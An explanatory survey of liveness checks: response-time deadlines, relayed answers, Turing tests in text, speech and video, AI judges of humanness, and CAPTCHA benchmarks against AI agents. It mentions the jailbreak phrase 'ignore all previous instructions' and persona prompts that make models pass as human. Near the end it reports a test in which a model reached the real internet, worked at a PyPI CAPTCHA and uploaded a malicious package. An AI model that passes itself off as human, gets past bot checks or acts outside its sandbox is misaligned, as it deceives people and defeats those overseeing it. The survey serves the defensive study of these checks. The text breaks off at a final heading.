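# Liveness and real-time interaction as proof of human authorship

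## What a live test can show, and how fast machines now respond

A liveness test requires a response on the spot and uses it as evidence that a human is responding. Banks have customers turn their heads in front of a phone camera before opening an account. Examiners have students explain an essay aloud. Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people and, in theory, hard for automated programs. When these checks work, they establish liveness, which means that the response was produced in reaction to the request and not recorded or prepared beforehand.

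For decades, people could safely assume that anything answering promptly and sensibly was a person. Machines could store and replay material, but they could not hold a conversation or appear on camera in real time. The assumption held only because of these limits, which machines no longer have.

### Presence, uniqueness and authorship

Passing a live test can be evidence for three different claims, which people often conflate when they talk about "proving you're human." Human presence is the claim that a living person is taking part in the interaction. Uniqueness is the claim that the person behind an account has no other accounts. Human authorship is the claim that a person composed the content rather than copying or reciting what a machine composed.

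Suppose a job candidate in a video interview reads out a language model's answers as they scroll just below the camera. There is human presence but no human authorship, because the candidate is a living person who composed none of the answers. The interview also gives no evidence of uniqueness, since the same person may have sat another interview last week under another name. Human authorship can also occur without human presence on a call, as when someone writes a statement and has a synthetic voice read it over the phone the next day.

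In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) recreated the reading-aloud case in the laboratory. They trained people in speech shadowing, which means repeating words from an earpiece as they arrive, and fed them the output of Cleverbot, a chatbot of the time. In one experiment, 58 participants talked with an interlocutor for ten minutes, then said whether its words came from a chatbot or from a person pretending to be one. The words always came from the chatbot, but participants who faced a person were more likely to think a human was composing them than participants who read the replies on a screen. In a further experiment, where participants did not know that a chatbot was involved, the vast majority of those facing a person sensed nothing robotic.

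The quality of Cleverbot's conversation can't explain this, because when interrogators knew that one of two speakers was voicing a bot, 18 out of 20 worked out which. The second experiment used a single trained speaker, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it isolates the mistake of inferring a human author from the presence of a human speaker.

### Challenge and response

The standard way to test for liveness is a challenge-response test, in which the verifier sends an unpredictable request and judges the reply. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that uses this method to screen phone calls for cloned voices. The verifier sends a challenge *c*, the caller returns a response *r*, and the verifier computes a function *V(r)*, which outputs pass or fail. One random number picks the kind of task, such as humming, and a second picks the instance,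 such as a particular tune.

Verifiers choose challenges at random to defeat recordings. If there are *N* equally likely challenges and a cheat holds recorded answers to *k* of them, playback succeeds with probability *k/N*, or (*k/N*)ⁿ over *n* independent rounds. Asking a caller to read out a random six-digit number makes *N* a million. That figure slightly overstates the test's strength, because a cheat with ten clips, one per digit, can splice together any of the million numbers. A voice model can generate any of them equally easily, without stored answers. An unpredictable request therefore ensures only that the reply is produced after the request.

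Live voice conversion has already defeated one test. Yasur and colleagues describe rtCAPTCHA, an earlier scheme in which a caller read a text puzzle aloud while software compared the face and voice with those of a registered user. Its security depended on attackers being unable to produce the victim's face and voice in real time. With live conversion, an attacker could read the puzzle aloud while software changed their voice to the victim's.

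In the design by Yasur and colleagues, callers must do things that the voice converters of 2023 had not been trained on, such as singing or talking over a hand clap. A caller passes only if four scores stay under their thresholds: how distorted the reply sounds, how far the voice differs from the caller's voice before the challenge, how likely it is that the caller skipped the task, and how long the reply took to start. The distortion score relies on the current limits of generators, which Yasur and colleagues concede future systems may not share. The timing score relies on speed, since the first sound is expected within roughly a second of the start signal.

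### The timing argument

A response deadline limits latency, the delay between a request and the start of the reply. The verifier rejects any reply that starts after the deadline, so it can falsely reject an honest human who is too slow or falsely accept a machine that is fast enough. If *H* is a person's latency, *M* is a machine's and *D* is the deadline, the false rejection rate is P(*H* > *D*). The false acceptance rate is P(*M* ≤ *D*), assuming the machine's answer is good enough in every other respect.

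In a hypothetical example, people's response latencies follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. A machine's latencies have the same standard deviation but a mean of 2 seconds. Engineers then reduce the machine's mean to 0.75 seconds without changing its standard deviation.

| Deadline | Honest people rejected | Machine accepted, mean 2 s | Machine accepted, mean 0.75 s |
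|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 84% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 1.00 s | 50% | under 0.1% | 84% |
| 1.25 s | 16% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1.50 s | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.75 s | 0.1% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 2.00 s | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

A 1.5-second deadline works well against the 2-second machine, accepting 2.3% of its replies and rejecting 2.3% of people. Against the 0.75-second machine, the same deadline stops only one reply in a thousand and still rejects 2.3% of people. To reduce the faster machine's acceptance rate to 2.3%, the verifier would have to shorten the deadline to 0.25 seconds, which 99.9% of people would miss.

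The result holds even if response times don't follow bell curves. Suppose that by any deadline *D*, the machine has started at least as large a share of its replies as people have of theirs, so that P(*M* ≤ *D*) ≥ P(*H* ≤ *D*). The two error rates are the share of machine replies that meet the deadline, P(*M* ≤ *D*), and the share of human replies that miss it, P(*H* > *D*). Their sum is at least P(*H* ≤ *D*) + P(*H* > *D*), which is 1. A verifier who ignored the clock and tossed a coin would also have error rates that sum to 1. So once a machine is this fast, no deadline beats a coin toss, and the test still fails people who are slow to reply, such as the elderly, second-language speakers and anyone on a bad connection.

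The opposite rule, rejecting replies that come too early or too regularly, fails against a fast machine because the machine can delay its replies. It can slow its fastest tenth of replies to match the fastest tenth of human replies, then do the same for the slower ones until its latencies match the human distribution exactly. Because delay is easy to add but hard to remove, timing can prove that a person is replying only when the replies come faster than machines can produce them.

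In a subtler version, the verifier checks how response time varies with the question. People answer yes-or-no questions faster than open ones, and agree faster than they disagree, so a machine that always responded after the same delay would stand out. The machine can again get around this by waiting, but it has to vary the delay with the question, so the test now depends on how well it imitates human timing rather than how fast it can respond.

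### How fast people answer

The usual human benchmark comes from research on conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared the timing of ordinary talk in ten languages, some spoken by small indigenous communities and some by many millions of people, and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlap and silence. Across the sample, the average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

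Average response times in conversation vary widely around the familiar figure of 200 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, list averages by language, from 7 milliseconds in Japanese through 236 in English to 468 in Danish. They point out that the coders counted nods and audible in-breaths as the start of an answer, which lowers the averages. Other studies of English in their table give averages of 410 to 480 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent comparison of 24 languages that gave a figure of 59 milliseconds.

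To reply this quickly, people must be predicting the end of the other person's turn and preparing their answer while still listening, because producing even a single word takes the brain 600 milliseconds or more. Levinson and Torreira calculate that someone who waited for silence before reacting would need at least 550 milliseconds, about 200 to recognise the silence and another 350 to choose between two answers that were both ready. In the large collections of recorded talk that they review, between 70 and 82% of all changes of speaker happen within 500 milliseconds.

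People can reply within 200 milliseconds only because conversation is predictable, whereas a challenge-response test depends on a request that nobody can predict. Without the chance to prepare, a speaker needs 600 milliseconds to produce a word and, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, well over a second to produce a sentence from scratch. The one-second limit that Yasur and colleagues set is workable because their system reads out the instructions before starting the clock at a tone, which gives the caller time to prepare. A verifier who asks an unexpected question has to allow more than a second, and a machine can use that extra time too.

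### How fast machines answer

Until recently, most voice assistants chained three programs together. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read it aloud. The next generation handled sound within one model but still took turns, relying on a small component called a turn detector to predict when the user had finished. Predicting this too early cut people off, and predicting it too late slowed the conversation.

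A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time instead of waiting for its turn. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes the company's version, TML-Interaction-Small, which takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, generates 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. Because silence and interruptions are part of the stream, no separate component has to detect the end of a turn. On FD-bench, a benchmark for conversational timing, the model starts its reply after 0.40 seconds, which is faster than the average Danish or Lao speaker in the ten-language study.

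OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-Live, which replaced the voice mode in ChatGPT in July 2026. Uberti and Malkani's engineering account, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026), published that August, describes the latency only as "sub-second". Agora, which sells real-time audio networks, measured it in *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). The company played recorded speech to an iPhone through an artificial mouth, thirty times per condition, and read the delays off the waveforms.

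| System | Seconds to first sound | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 | Thinking Machines, FD-bench |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | same |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | same |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | same |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | same |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 1.63 | same |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 | same |
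| GPT-Live-1 | about 1.1 | Agora, on a phone |
| ChatGPT's earlier turn-based voice mode | about 1.3 | same |
| ChatGPT's original three-program voice mode | about 5 | same |

The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, since Agora's include delays from the phone, the network and the playback. Even so, 1.1 seconds is slow for a chat between friends. Levinson and Torreira report that listeners take gaps of 600 milliseconds or more as a hint that an unwelcome answer is coming. But 1.1 seconds is an unremarkable delay before answering an unexpected question. Agora also found that the typical delay was only 205 milliseconds shorter than in the previous voice mode, while the standard deviation had fallen nearly fivefold, to 104 milliseconds. When a test sets a deadline, this variation matters more than the typical delay, because a system that occasionally takes over two seconds will sometimes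 get caught.

Voice models used to reason less accurately when they responded faster. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 answered 71.8% of spoken reasoning problems correctly when it started speaking after 1.12 seconds, and 96.6% when it started after 2.33 seconds. Newer systems avoid most of this tradeoff by splitting the work between two models. A fast model handles the conversation. When a question needs a search or more careful reasoning, the fast model sends the whole conversation so far to a slower model, keeps talking, and works in the result when it arrives. On the same kind of problem, Thinking Machines' model scores 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the slower model. Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI shortens the wait further by loading the conversation into the slower model at the start of the call, before it receives any questions. They acknowledge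 that the voice model can fill a short gap but not an arbitrarily long one.

A machine's first sound may be only "let me check that", before the real answer begins. Agora proposes separately timing the acknowledgement, the start of the real answer, and its end. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* stops its clock at the caller's first audible sound, so a machine could meet the deadline by saying "um". Timing the real answer is stricter, but people also say "let me think", so the deadline would need to allow time for that.

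OpenAI began selling its voice model to developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The model supports phone calls, and developers can choose which slower model runs behind it. The voice layer costs 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour, plus whatever the slower model costs. Listeners may still be able to tell such voices from human ones, even when the replies arrive on time.

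Machines can meet a response deadline more easily in text than in speech, and a deadline long enough for human typists cannot exclude language models. A voice system has to produce about 150 words a minute to match the pace of speech, while an ordinary typist manages perhaps 40, so a 30-word reply takes the typist 45 seconds. Even the original ChatGPT voice mode, with its five-second delay, wrote its reply and started reading it aloud well within that time.

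A cheat who is willing to sit in front of the camera on a video call only needs to change their face. Yasur and colleagues noted in 2023 that some tools could already do this live from a single photograph, though with flaws that a trained person or a program might catch. If nobody is in front of the camera, a machine has to generate the whole picture. TML-Interaction-Small watches video but produces only text and sound, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that the system launched without video. To appear on a call, either one would need a separate program to draw a speaking face, and that program's delay would also count against the deadline.

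### Relay

The other general weakness of live tests is relay, which means passing a challenge to another person or machine and returning the answer as one's own. Relay does not require a fast machine. A beginner who plays two chess masters at once, copying each master's moves onto the other board, plays both games at master strength.

The hidden answerer can be a person or a machine. A program can send a puzzle it can't solve to a paid human, so that a living person produces the answer but the account still belongs to the program. A candidate reading from a screen does the reverse, relaying a machine's answers. People can also relay the words of other people. Corti and Gillespie recount how, some decades ago, the psychologist Stanley Milgram spoke through the earpieces of 11- and 12-year-old children, who repeated his words while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed.

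Randomising the challenge is no defence here, because the hidden answerer responds to the actual challenge as it is posed. A deadline helps only if going through the answerer takes long enough. The total delay is the time needed to get the challenge to the answerer, compose the answer, and deliver it through the person or program in front. The last step is short for a speaker with an earpiece, since people practised at repeating speech as they hear it can trail the source by as little as a few hundred milliseconds. In 2015 the first step was the bottleneck. Corti and Gillespie judged speech recognition too slow and inaccurate, so a researcher in the next room typed the participant's words into Cleverbot. *The Body That Speaks* likewise attributes most of the delay in such set-ups to the typing and to the equipment that carries the words back. A voice model that listens to the conversation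 directly removes the need for a typist. The remaining delay is the time the person in front needs to take in an answer and say it, which matters most in examinations and interviews.

Yasur and colleagues built an identity check into their protocol that compares the caller's voice before and during the challenge. This stops a caller from handing the phone to someone else for the difficult part. It doesn't detect help given through an earpiece, because the same person speaks throughout.

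## The Turing test in text and in speech

The simplest live test is an open conversation. The verifier can ask anything, so every question is an unpredictable challenge. The verifier judges from the answers whether a person is giving them. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed such a test in 1950 as a way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers still argue about that use of it, but the test also has a more practical use in measuring how often people mistake a machine for a human.

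### The three-party test

In Turing's design, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine. Both try to pass as the human, and the interrogator has to say which one is. Many modern studies use a two-party version, in which the judge talks to a single witness and answers "human" or "machine". The three-party version is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Its results are also easier to interpret, because a machine that is judged to be the human half the time is indistinguishable from one. A 50% pass rate in a two-party test means little unless we also know how often the same judges accept real people.

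Older language models did badly on the Turing test. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges who chatted live with a person and with GPT-3.5 picked out the machine every time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a very different result with newer models. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw both chats side by side and had five minutes to decide. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. Software delayed each machine's messages according to their length, so that a fast reply would not give it away.

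The machines were GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The language models received a basic prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them the rules and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played with a persona prompt, which added an instruction to imitate a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

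| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 did much better with the persona, and without it did not score significantly higher than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can act like people but are less good at working out what that requires. This limitation does little to help a verifier, because a cheat can supply the persona in a one-paragraph prompt.

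### What a 73% pass rate means

Each game has one human and one machine, so if interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, they chose the real person in 27%. Random guessing would have found the human in about 50% of games, so the interrogators must have noticed some difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or departs from their idea of a machine. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The human witnesses weren't told to play a slangy introvert, and might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been.

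For a verifier who relies on conversation, each of these mistakes means accepting a machine and rejecting an honest person. Most verifiers have no known human to compare against, so their position is closer to the two-party test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where undergraduates judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people 71% of the time. The false acceptance rate of 77% and false rejection rate of 29% add up to 106%, slightly worse than the 100% expected from a coin toss. If half of all applicants were machines like this one, only 48% of those who passed would be human, so passing would be weak evidence of being a machine.

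These judges were laypeople with nothing at stake, and trained or motivated verifiers may do better. But correctly identifying a human shows only that a human is present, not that the human authored the words.

### Longer conversations, shared background and better questions

Because five minutes may seem too short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations. 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona prompt over the human in 59% of games, LLaMa with the same prompt in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

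LLaMa was the only language model tested at both lengths. Its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, but with about 150 games in each condition, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, though this may reflect the change of model rather than the extra time. Tripling the length therefore helped the interrogators a little at most, and they still could not reliably identify the human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that conversations of an hour or more might still expose a machine.

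Shared background looks more promising as a way to detect machines. The undergraduates were better than the Prolific workers at spotting every machine, especially LLaMa. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because students could ask each other about campus slang or where to get lunch, but they did not test this explanation, and the two groups differed in other ways. The undergraduates were much younger, asked more logic and maths questions, and did better with almost every type of question. The researchers had also given the models some of the shared background in advance, including the current psychology class schedule. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over another student as the human in 69% of games.

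Interrogators mostly asked unhelpful questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed the witness's opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least effective, probably because models have trained on so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

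The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Few people tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. A cheat could also tell the model in advance how to react to such messages. One of the most reliable reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know, but a machine can fake ignorance too.

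### Speech

In speech, a machine has to sound human as well as choose the right words, and the voice systems of 2025 could not do both. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 28 people talk with nine systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a recording studio. The conversations typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers put these recordings into an online game, along with conversations between people and dialogues read by speech synthesisers, and 397 players made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human.

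No system passed the test. Players mistook the machines for people 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, but recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Players who knew more about AI did better. The most experienced were right 79% of the time, and the least experienced 64%.

The people in the studio conversed live, but the judges could only listen to recordings. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses, removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, and discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI. All of this should have made the machines harder to identify.

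Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 qualities to find out what distinguished the machines from humans. The systems scored close to humans for logical coherence and for remembering what the other speaker had told them, and their pronunciation was good. They fell short mainly in delivery. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they put weak or misplaced stress on important words, and they seldom said "um" or took an audible breath. Their voices expressed little emotion, while their words were too formal and too eager to please. Told of a plan to spend five days travelling around Korea, a system might answer, "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" The researchers had asked some of the systems to play a friend or a parent and to sound more human, but they still did not pass as human in speech, although role-playing had worked so well in text.

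Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, before the full-duplex models of mid-2026. Some of the weaknesses may have persisted since then. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", a June 2026 evaluation of four commercial voice systems. Newer benchmarks such as *InteractionBench* (2026) measure timing and task accuracy, not whether a listener takes the voice for a person.

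A later live video test comes from Tavus, a company promoting its own video avatars. In October 2026 it announced that 48% of people who had a one-minute call with its Griffin model, without knowing what it was, believed they had been talking to a real person. *First to Pass the "Video Turing Test"* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, puts this at 26 out of 54 people, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. Griffin listens while it talks, and generates a voice and a moving body together from a single reference photograph.

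With 54 participants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 61%. The participants judged one caller at a time, so the 48% should be compared with how often they would have accepted a real human on the same kind of call. It does not mean that Griffin was nearly indistinguishable from a person, as it would in a three-party test. Even so, the increase from 2.4% is far too large to be chance, and it is a warning for any scheme that issues credentials after paired video conversations. According to Zhang Mengran, Tavus has restricted the model to a few trusted testers because people so easily mistake it for a human.

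### Automated judges

Software can tell humans from machines in conversation better than people can, but general-purpose AI models often do worse than people. Li and colleagues played their recordings to nine such models, which were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. Machines had produced two-thirds of the recordings in this test, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 67%, higher than any of the nine models.

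Several of the models were biased the opposite way and labelled almost everything human. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the human conversations but only 27% of those with a voice system. The same bias appears in text. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people into three-minute group chats with small, freely available language models and asked everyone, including the models, who was human. The people were right 72% of the time and the models 47%, largely because the models labelled too many participants as human. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

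Specialised training can fix this. Li and colleagues trained an audio model to score recordings on their 18 qualities, then used a simple classifier to turn the scores into a verdict. The verdict was right 96% of the time, but the training and test recordings came from the same collection. Accuracy was similar on outside recordings, but these were of people and speech synthesisers, so its accuracy against newer conversational systems is unknown.

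In text, the strongest recent models can now tell humans from machines more accurately than people can, without special training. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave software 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had the human witness. The table shows how often each judge was right, with the human figures based on the original interrogators' verdicts.

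| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

The software did better than the interrogators, even though they could ask their own questions and it had only the transcripts. This reverses a result in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), where both people and AI models who read transcripts did worse than the interrogators who had held the conversations. Longer conversations did not reliably help the software or human judges, and a persona prompt removed most of the software's advantage over chance.

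The persona did not fool GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable the wording is to a language model. GPTZero judged 89% of the pairs correctly. It did poorly with ELIZA, whose fixed rules produce text unlike a language model's, and picked the human over ELIZA only 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time.

A verifier with one applicant and no known human for comparison should expect lower accuracy. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify conversations individually. The successful judges are also newer than the models they detected, and may have been trained on those models' writing. Hager and colleagues warn that developers could use the same transcripts to train models that are harder to detect.

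## CAPTCHAs and the traces people leave while solving them

An open conversation takes minutes of a judge's time, which is impractical for a website with millions of visitors. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") instead uses software to set a puzzle and mark the answer.

An online poll provided one early argument for CAPTCHAs. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues' *CAPTCHA* (2003), which formally defined these tests, describes the poll.

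### A test built on an unsolved problem

Under that definition, at least a share α of the population must pass the test with probability greater than β. The test must also rest on a hard AI problem, which is a set of questions that people can answer, that no current program can answer reliably in reasonable time, and that AI researchers agree are hard to automate. Reading distorted words qualifies as long as programs can't do it reliably. As in cryptography, a reduction links the test to the problem, so anyone with a program that passes the test with probability greater than η could use it to solve the problem.

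Nobody can prove that a program will never pass a CAPTCHA. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that, on a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself a program that passes. They therefore relied on the consensus among AI researchers that the underlying problem is hard, much as cryptographers do with factoring large numbers. They argued that a CAPTCHA is useful either way, because websites can use it to tell people from machines until someone breaks it, and breaking it would be an advance in AI.

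They also expected computers to solve CAPTCHAs eventually, since many researchers believed that all hard AI problems would be solved. A CAPTCHA only has to resist programs for the moments before the answer arrives, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. A website can therefore replace a broken puzzle without losing the protection it already gave.

Under the paper's rules, a CAPTCHA must not depend on a secret database or secret code. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers behind each puzzle. The paper also notes that a verifier can widen any gap between people and programs by repeating the test, but repetition doesn't help once programs do as well as people. If people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and a machine 50%, requiring at least eight correct answers out of ten would admit 93% of people and only about 5% of machines, though few visitors would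 put up with ten puzzles.

The idea of the CAPTCHA is slightly older than the name. Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco trace it to an unpublished 1997 manuscript by the computer scientist Moni Naor and date the first practical system, the search engine AltaVista's distorted text, to 1998. Text puzzles spread, and attackers learned to read them. *Video CAPTCHAs* cites reports that programs broke Microsoft's Hotmail puzzle up to 60% of the time. Neural networks then became better than people at reading distorted text, so websites turned to grids of photographs, and later to small logic games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons. By 2024, image recognition software could solve Google's photograph grids too. Von Ahn and colleagues had foreseen AI advances, but the advances came mostly from general work on image recognition, which made the puzzles solvable as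 a side effect.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 could solve

Earlier attackers had to train a separate program for each type of puzzle. A model that handles both images and text can read the instructions and try any type. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave 378 puzzles of 18 types to seven such models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only the instructions a human visitor would see, the models solved an average of 42% on the first attempt. GPT-5 did best, at 59%.

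Success rates varied widely around the average. The models passed 11 of the 18 CAPTCHA types more than 40% of the time, including picking out an animal and finding a path. Websites usually allow a few tries, and a solver with success rate *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of passing at least once in *k* independent attempts. At 40%, three attempts give a 78% chance of passing, and at 60%, a 94% chance. GPT-5 took tens of seconds per attempt on these types and cost less than 10 cents per success.

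On average, the models solved six types of CAPTCHA less than 20% of the time, even when Wang and colleagues rewrote the instructions to help them. One of these, rotating an object to match another, looked breakable after two worked examples raised GPT-5's score from 0% to 50%. The other five were clicking icons in order, placing a dot at the end of a path, picking the largest area, adding up dice, and selecting the squares that contain an object. Each success on the hard types cost between ten and a hundred times as much as on the easy ones. With worked examples, GPT-5 took an average of 43 seconds per attempt, and over 90 seconds for the dice.

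The models' written reasoning suggests why. GPT-5 often described the right target and then clicked hundreds of pixels away from it. On one dice puzzle, it explained the rules correctly but answered 92 when the total was 69. Wang and colleagues used this weakness to make an easy puzzle harder for models. The solver had to click within 15 pixels of each of an animal's visible eyes, instead of choosing pictures of the animal. GPT-5's score fell from over 95% to zero, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 23%. Wang and colleagues argue that people would find the new version natural, but they report no human results for it.

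In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as agents, which are AI systems that operate a browser by themselves. The best agents solved older logic puzzles 80 to 100% of the time. The researchers then designed 27 new formats around what they call the cognitive gap between people, who often see at a glance what to do, and agents, which take a screenshot, write out a plan and check each step. The new formats make the agents' approach fail, for example by showing a shape that is visible only while it moves, or by requiring the solver to track a folding box or drag a jigsaw piece into place.

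People solved 98.8% of these puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Some agents failed because they took the wrong kind of action, such as pressing "submit" on a jigsaw without dragging anything. More reasoning helped little. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% with minimal reasoning and 3.2% with high reasoning.

Part of this gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the formats. They kept a format only if Gemini 3 Flash failed it more than 70% of the time on trial puzzles and people passed it more than 90% of the time, so similar models were likely to score low too. The results show that such puzzles existed in early 2026, but they are weak evidence of how long the puzzles will stay hard for models. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved three in five of the ordinary jigsaws.

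Liu and colleagues also describe attacks on their puzzles as "financially ruinous", but their figures support this only for the most expensive models. GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, and its scores are consistent with 8 solved puzzles out of 135, or about $390 per solved puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for the full set of 519 and solved about 14, or less than 50 cents per solved puzzle. Solving time protects the puzzles better than cost does, because the high-reasoning models could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

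The third benchmark used newer models and more familiar puzzles. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. They first showed each puzzle on a clean page, then surrounded it with distracting content. They also made harder versions of five types. For eight types, they ran a version that checked the action trace, which is the record of clicks, drags and changes on the page. In that version, a correct answer counted only if the trace fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. The table gives average success rates.

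| Agent | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Answer only (8 types) | Answer and trace (same 8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 66% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 51% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 30% | 5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20% | 21% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
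| GLM-5V | 16% | 16% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

Clutter had a modest effect on the leading agents. Difficulty mattered more. On the five puzzle types with harder versions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 98% to 62%. The trace check had the largest effect on that agent, although the puzzles and the model were the same. But Song and colleagues give no human pass rate for any of these conditions, and a check that rejects three-quarters of an agent's correct answers could also reject many people's.

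All three benchmarks tested models that their developers have since replaced, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. In an incident that became public in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model, reached the real internet during a hacking test and tried to register an account with PyPI, a public store of Python software. The registration page had a CAPTCHA. Dmytro Sizov's *Anthropic Finds That Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the model's attempts to solve it fill hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) quotes a passage describing how the model went over the same shapes, unable to pick the odd one out, until the puzzle expired. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the model eventually uploaded its malicious package,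 so the CAPTCHA only delayed it.

Specialised solvers do much better than that episode suggests. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, reprints the summary of a study whose solver passed 85% of puzzles across 16 types and improved with use. The researchers simulated a year in which the website changed its images every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered each time. *CaptchaArena* (2026) provides a large dataset for training agents on interactive puzzles. A benchmark of general-purpose models therefore gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

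### From the answer to the way of solving it

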